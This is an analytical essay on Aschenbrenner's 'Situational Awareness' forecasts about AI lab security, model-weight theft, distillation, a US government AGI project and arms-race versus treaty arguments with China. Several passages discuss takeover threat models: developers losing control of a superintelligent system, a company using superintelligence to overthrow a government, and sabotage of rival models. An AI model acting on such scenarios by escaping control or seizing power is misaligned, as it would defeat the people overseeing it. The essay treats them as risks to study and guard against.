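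RAND's report partly agrees. A stolen training method is only valuable to someone with enough chips, data and engineers, so its value depends heavily on who steals it. North Korea could do little with most training methods, but Chinese labs have trained models within months of the frontier, so they clearly have the skills.

But the same evidence weakens the case for secrecy, because a lab with the skill to use a stolen method can often discover it independently. RAND gives DeepSeek as an example of new algorithms making up for a shortage of chips. Edison notes in a scorecard of the essay's predictions that analysts at Epoch AI credit the company with real architectural advances. Theft would matter most for discoveries that skilled engineers would not make on their own for years, and nobody outside the labs knows how many of those exist.

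Stolen weights would get around the problem, because a model that automates AI research would bring much of the missing expertise with it.

### The cost of secrecy

Strict security slows research, but Aschenbrenner argues that it is better to work at 90% of full speed and keep the whole lead than to work at full speed and lose it to theft. He adds that any lab that tightened security alone would fall behind its American competitors, so all of them need to accept the slowdown together. If they wait for an emergency, he expects the government to impose much harsher measures all at once.

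Aschenbrenner compares perfect security with total leakage, but the real choice is less favorable to security. If Chinese labs would improve their algorithms at 80% of the American pace without stealing anything, a 10% slowdown from security would remove half of the yearly growth in the American lead. Security would then help only if leaks would otherwise remove more than half. If the Chinese pace were 90%, the slowdown would stop the lead from growing at all. Security could still be worthwhile for protecting the existing lead, particularly just before an intelligence explosion.

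The 10% figure is also only an illustration. Thiergart thinks the extreme separation of knowledge typical of secret government programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies, and that US security clearances take too long for an industry with so many foreign engineers. At the highest security level in RAND's report, no researcher could work in more than one of the most sensitive areas, although AI research often depends on combining ideas from several. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed that such measures work and are expensive, but disagreed about whether the secrets justify the expense.

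Cost is another obstacle. The Palisade director guessed that full protection might take a third of an AI company's budget. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that a company pays for any added security while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society, so even a well-run company will tend to buy too little.

### Fermi's graphite

Aschenbrenner's main historical argument for secrecy comes from the race to build the atomic bomb. In 1940, the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could probably serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can continue. His colleague Leo Szilard begged him not to publish. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. A few months later, the German physicist Walther Bothe mismeasured how much graphite absorbs neutrons and had no published result to check his measurement against. The Germans chose heavy water instead,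 which Aschenbrenner calls "a decisive wrong path" that doomed their project.

Historians of the German project, such as Mark Walker, give the mistake much less weight. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, soon showed that impurities could explain Bothe's result, but the army considered sufficiently pure graphite too expensive. Heavy water was also workable, and an American reactor ran on it in 1944. Above all, the German army concluded in early 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the project always received far fewer resources than the American one.

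Fermi's silence may have denied Germany a useful option, but it probably didn't decide the race, because Germany's industrial effort was too small to exploit the result even if it had known it. China has a large AI industry and would gain more from a leaked discovery, though it is also much more likely to correct a mistake without help.

### The forecast and the record

The forecast's window of 12 to 24 months ended in June 2026. The best-documented theft predates the forecast and so cannot confirm it. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential AI files in 2022 and 2023, apparently including designs for Google's AI chips, and founded a start-up in China. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Aschenbrenner stresses that Google failed to notice the copying at the time, and he thinks Ding was caught only because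 he was careless afterwards. The case does show how easily an insider could take files from a company with good security.

There is no publicly confirmed case of China stealing a frontier model's weights or a key training method from an American lab. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. They could use the model for about two weeks but did not take the weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

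The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none occurred, because states try to hide their thefts. The Palisade director pointed out that most targets in leaked American intelligence files never appeared in public reports of hacking. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed that China was downloading all American AI research every night. That seems unlikely, since Chinese labs would then have had less reason to copy American models through the American companies' public services. However, a spy agency might not share everything it steals with companies.

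Reasoning models offer a better test. Aschenbrenner had named reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, as one of the breakthroughs to protect. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, which relied on it, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own four months later. China therefore had a major breakthrough well before his deadline, with no known theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the idea of reasoning models as one that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Aschenbrenner was right that the advance would spread quickly, but better security would not have stopped people from learning that it worked.

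### Distillation

American labs say Chinese companies also copy their models by distillation, which passes on some of a model's capability but not its weights or training recipe. In a policy paper, Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers to train on. In September 2026, Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic competes with both companies, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of their progress came from Claude.

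The paper says China is close to the frontier because of its talent and two workarounds: using American models, including through distillation, and getting access to restricted American chips. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing both channels. The paper does not count theft from inside the labs as one of these workarounds, although Aschenbrenner had considered stolen secrets the most likely way for China to stay competitive. A company has little incentive to emphasize its own vulnerability, but the difference matters for policy because an isolated data center would not stop distillation as long as the lab sold access to the model.

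Labs could make it harder for rivals to learn from their best models by no longer selling access to them. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues expect more of the value of frontier models to come from research the models do inside the company. Rivals could not query a model kept for internal use, so they would have to steal it, and protecting the weights would matter more than it does now.

### Time or denial

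A broader objection to the security program concerns open-weight models. Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard written with substantial help from Claude, rates as wrong Aschenbrenner's prediction that open models would fade. If anyone can download a model close to the frontier within months, Edison argues, locking down the labs "buys time, not denial". Distillation makes the problem worse because it lets rivals copy capability that the labs thought they had protected. The United States then gains less from a concentration of chips than Aschenbrenner assumed, and the case for an arms race weakens.

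A reader of the scorecard, NickLaing, replied that open models were still far behind and that investors clearly believed the leading companies had something to protect. Edison acknowledged that a narrower version of the prediction had held up, since the best models were still closed. But heavy investment shows only that people expect these companies to stay ahead, and they could stay ahead even if everyone else got the same capabilities a little later. Edison would reconsider the verdict if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models, or if open models proved to depend largely on distillation and the labs blocked it.

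In the contest with China, Aschenbrenner mainly wants to gain time, because a rapid intelligence explosion would make each month of lead far more valuable. If progress only doubles in speed, extreme secrecy becomes harder to justify. Edison's objection therefore depends as much on the speed of the intelligence explosion as on the quality of open models.

Open releases by Chinese labs are more damaging to Aschenbrenner's other reason for security, which is to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and rogue states. A delay of some months gives governments time to prepare defenses, but after that anyone can download a similar model and remove its safeguards. Protecting American weights cannot prevent this if a Chinese lab publishes its own. According to Anthropic's paper, Chinese labs seem to be moving away from open releases. That would make secrecy more effective, but only while those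 labs also kept their weights safe.

Thiergart argues that strong security would still matter even if China caught up completely. Once AI systems do most AI research, each side has more to gain from sabotaging the other's models or training data, and a lab that lost even a few weeks might never recover its position. The measures that keep spies out would also make sabotage harder.

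## The government project and the case against a race

Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company can protect its models from a determined state, and he expects the US government to reach the same conclusion. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

### What The Project would look like

In the project Aschenbrenner sketches, the leading labs merge into a national effort, more or less voluntarily. Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. The government would not have to nationalize the labs. Aschenbrenner thinks the arrangement could resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps as a joint venture between the government, the labs and the cloud companies. That would give private companies an unusually large role in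 a weapon of mass destruction, since companies make parts for American nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a complete one.

Aschenbrenner proposes that a coalition of democracies would pool its talent and chip industry. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and the United States combined their work on the atomic bomb. The precedent is mixed, because Congress passed a law three years later that ended most of the sharing.

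Aschenbrenner stresses that his main claim is a forecast, not a recommendation. As evidence, he cites how suddenly governments can act. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in America took Covid seriously, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The atomic bomb project took longer to get going. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, but Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort didn't begin until December 1941. With AI, Aschenbrenner expects officials to act after a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon, or after they discover Chinese spies in the labs.

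But in both precedents, the emergency had already begun when the government acted. Hospitals were filling up in 2020, and much of the world was at war in 1941. The government has also left powerful technology in private hands before, including the search and social media companies, which can monitor and influence the public on a vast scale. The forecast is also loose enough that either a defense contract or a full takeover would count as The Project, which makes the prediction more likely to come true but less informative.

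### Three reasons for wanting it

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is almost enough to justify The Project, because only the state can provide some of the protection he wants, such as physical defense of the data centers. But the government could protect several private labs in the same way, so this argument supports close cooperation more than a merger.

In his argument about the chain of command, Aschenbrenner also warns that a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and that by then AI would have replaced most of the employees who could have refused to help. He would rather rely on courts, elections and officers who disobey illegal orders than on the special boards of AI labs, which "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also suggests that the Senate should confirm The Project's key officials, in contrast to the secrecy of the Manhattan Project,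 which even the vice president did not know about.

The third reason is safety. Competing companies would be tempted to race through the intelligence explosion, while a single project could use part of the American lead to slow down. Aschenbrenner considers regulation too slow. He imagines leaders deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety tests look ambiguous, just as intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights. He isn't confident that a government project would handle such decisions well, but he thinks start-ups would do worse.

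### The case against an early treaty

An agreement with China could also provide more time, but *Situational Awareness* dismisses the idea as "fanciful". Aschenbrenner mainly worries about breakout, in which one party secretly rushes to gain an advantage before the others can respond. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s could tolerate that risk because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so a cheater gained little by building some more. Near-total disarmament and limits on fast-changing technology are much less stable, because a small secret program can upset the balance. If a lead of months on superintelligence is decisive, a cheater has to hide its program only for that long.

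Aschenbrenner would have the United States wait to negotiate with China until it was clearly going to win. It would then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. He compares this to the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which countries that gave up the bomb received help with civilian nuclear energy.

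The timing of this offer is a problem. China would have the most reason to attack just when it learned that it was losing, and it could not hold the United States to a promise once American superintelligence could disarm it. The nuclear precedent doesn't quite fit either. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the 1960s, when neither had won and each could already destroy the other, and the treaty let both keep their weapons.

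### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept Aschenbrenner's premises for the sake of argument and draw the opposite conclusion. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. A race would then expose the United States to three dangers, one after another.

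The first risk is war. A state that expects a rival to neutralize its nuclear weapons has reason to attack the rival's data centers and chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles to try to keep the war limited. The United States could avoid this risk only if China did not understand the stakes, could not see the project or expected to win. If China did not understand the stakes, it would not be racing. A project of this size could not realistically be kept secret. And if China expected to win, the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. Better security would not solve the problem, because China would have more reason to destroy the technology if it could not steal it.

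Aschenbrenner concedes much of this. He writes that, at least initially, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", and explains in a footnote that each side will want to disable the other's superintelligence clusters before falling permanently behind. He sees this as a reason to build a large lead, while Katzke and Futerman see it as a reason not to race at all.

If the project survived, its developers might still lose control of what they had built, and a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. For the advantage to be decisive, capabilities would have to improve too quickly for rivals to catch up, which would leave the developers very little time to check whether their methods of control still worked.

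Even a superintelligence that people fully controlled could end American democracy, because the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China. Aschenbrenner relies on the constitutional chain of command to prevent this. But his fear of obedient robotic police applies as much to the American government as to the Chinese one. Automated forces would refuse illegal orders only if someone had designed them to, and a race leaves little time to do that.

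The paper's argument is strongest against people who already share Aschenbrenner's view of superintelligence. If the military advantage came gradually, there would be less reason to race or to attack first. Much of the danger would remain without The Project, since a private American lab on the verge of superintelligence would threaten China too.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

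| | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Only the United States races | 2, 0 | 12, 0 |
| Only China races | 0, 2 | 0, 12 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

*Payoff to the United States, then to China. The trust dilemma uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers. The prisoner's dilemma changes only the payoff for racing alone.*

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States gains by racing if China holds back, because it gets 12 instead of the 10 it would get by also holding back. In the trust dilemma, racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner still risks war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. The United States would therefore race only if it feared that China was racing.

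The payoffs also determine how much trust is necessary. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, its average payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on a treaty could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

But this threshold depends heavily on the payoffs, which are only illustrative. If racing alone were worth 9, the United States would need to be more than 50% confident that China would not race, and if it were worth more than 10, the United States would do better to race even if it were certain that China would not. If being left behind were worth −15 instead of 0, the threshold would rise from 11% to 67%. Aschenbrenner thinks that defeat could mean the end of freedom, so he would require far more than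 11% confidence.

### Whether anyone could verify a treaty

Arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and can check compliance without learning other secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general meets neither condition. They think a treaty limited to superintelligence would do better, because building it would take the largest data centers, which satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips would provide more checks.

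Satellites can find a data center, but they can't show what software it runs. A country could switch its commercial data centers from serving customers to running automated researchers without building anything new, and Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion to work in much this way. Katzke and Futerman admit in a footnote that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or if better algorithms made training runs much smaller. Algorithms have improved a great deal since then, as the modest computing power used to train Kimi K2 Thinking shows. Monitoring built into the chips could help, but in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a Gladstone AI study, Harris and Harris (2025) judged that tamper-proof versions were years away.

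Still, inspectors only have to catch a cheater before it finishes. If an intelligence explosion takes a year and the other side notices after three months, it can restart its own work three months behind, which might not be a decisive gap. Aschenbrenner's breakout argument is strong against a treaty that relies on satellites, but weaker against one that puts inspectors inside the data centers.

### Whether the forecast helps to create the race

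Critics have also objected that a forecast like Aschenbrenner's can bring about what it predicts. If officials come to see AI as a struggle for national survival, they start to regard joint limits as naive and the other side's precautions as preparations for war. Even a lead might not reassure them, just as the Manhattan Project continued after the Allies learned that Germany had no serious bomb program.

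Nathan Sears, a political scientist whose 2023 dissertation Katzke and Futerman cite, found a similar pattern in cases ranging from atomic energy to the ozone hole. Great powers tended to act together when they agreed that humanity as a whole was in danger, and failed to when they put national security first. The comparison has limits, because damaging the ozone layer offered no military advantage. But it undermines Aschenbrenner's claim that The Project is inevitable, since officials can choose which danger to put first.

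A related worry is that alarm in the US government could draw China's attention to superintelligence. China often follows Western ideas about which technologies matter. For example, it did not treat human gene editing as a route to national power, and after an international outcry it imprisoned the scientist who created the first gene-edited babies. If China would otherwise have paid little attention to superintelligence, the safest policy might be to secure the labs quietly. Aschenbrenner acknowledged this tradeoff on the Dwarkesh Podcast and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read him.

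Harris and Harris note that China announced a trillion yuan (about $137 billion at the time) of investment in AI infrastructure within days of the launch of Stargate, a large American data center project. They think the investment could be a first step toward a national superintelligence effort. It could also have been a response to Stargate, although China had probably been planning an investment of that size for some time.

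Other critics doubt that an American victory would make the world secure. Countries tend to combine against a dominant power, and technological superiority did not win the war in Afghanistan. If rivals could keep catching up, the United States would have to keep stopping them, by force if necessary. Aschenbrenner answers that American power also underwrote nuclear nonproliferation. But nuclear inspectors could concentrate on uranium and plutonium, which are hard to produce, while a thief can copy model weights. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

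### From the essay to Congress

Five months after Aschenbrenner published the series, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners approved. The commission proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies and a "DX" rating, which gives a project's orders priority over others. The funding and the use of contractors resemble The Project, but the recommendation does not mention lab security, safety or the chain of command, which are Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting the government involved.

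Harris and Harris write that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and that the idea reached the mainstream with Aschenbrenner's essay. They spent twelve months studying how such a project could work and interviewed more than 100 specialists. Like Aschenbrenner, they want much better security, and they say that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, though much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews. Their findings also make The Project look harder than it does in the essay:

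- China would notice the project's energy use from the start, and would probably speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort.
- Early research suggests that existing data centers cannot be made secure enough, and some parts for new ones have no supplier outside China.
- The Department of Energy would be the likeliest owner, but most of the specialists did not think the government could run the project day to day.
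- The project would cost well over $300 billion a year, so private investors would have to pay for much of it and would expect a return.

The last two points weaken Aschenbrenner's case for moving superintelligence out of private hands. If the labs supplied the expertise and investors the money, The Project would keep some of the commercial pressure he wants to escape. Harris and Harris also consider offensive operations against Chinese AI projects essential from the beginning, which would make the conflict Katzke and Futerman fear part of the plan. However, Harris and Harris note that none of the national security professionals they spoke to took cooperation with China seriously.

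### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Aschenbrenner's deadline for The Project is the end of 2028, so it could still happen on time. The development that sounds most like it is the "Super Intelligence Force", which President Trump announced on October 4, 2026, a few days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The vice president and the Treasury secretary are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

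An intelligence chief leads the force, which fits Aschenbrenner's picture, but so far it is a coordinating body. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that Trump did not say what powers it would have. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes plans for it to consult consumers and religious organizations, which is also very different from the few hundred researchers at a secret site that Aschenbrenner envisions.

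Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, also calls AI a weapon of mass destruction, but wants public control mainly to take AI away from "oligarchs".

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is about who should have the final say over a powerful model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger military systems. An appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that a California court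 had found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation.

Aschenbrenner's chain-of-command argument, under which an elected government, not a company, should decide how the military uses its weapons, favors the government in this case. But the case also shows why critics worry about concentrated power, since a company inside The Project would find it even harder to refuse the government. The courts have provided some of the oversight Aschenbrenner relies on, though they have disagreed with each other and would probably be too slow for an intelligence explosion. The Project would also need the labs to join, and the government has been pushing a leading one away.

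Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes regulation instead of a merger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. Labs might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If every American lab followed the same rule, they could use part of the national lead for safety work without merging, and a wait that long would fit within a seven-month lead. But the wait would not protect the labs from spies. Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

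The talks with China fit The Project least well, because Aschenbrenner expected a serious deal only after the United States had clearly won. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", while the Chinese government said that AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). According to Voice of America (November 2026), the US Treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. In September, the two governments had already announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. These steps require little trust and don't limit anyone's research, so they don't yet test Aschenbrenner's claim that a treaty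 would fail because one side would cheat.
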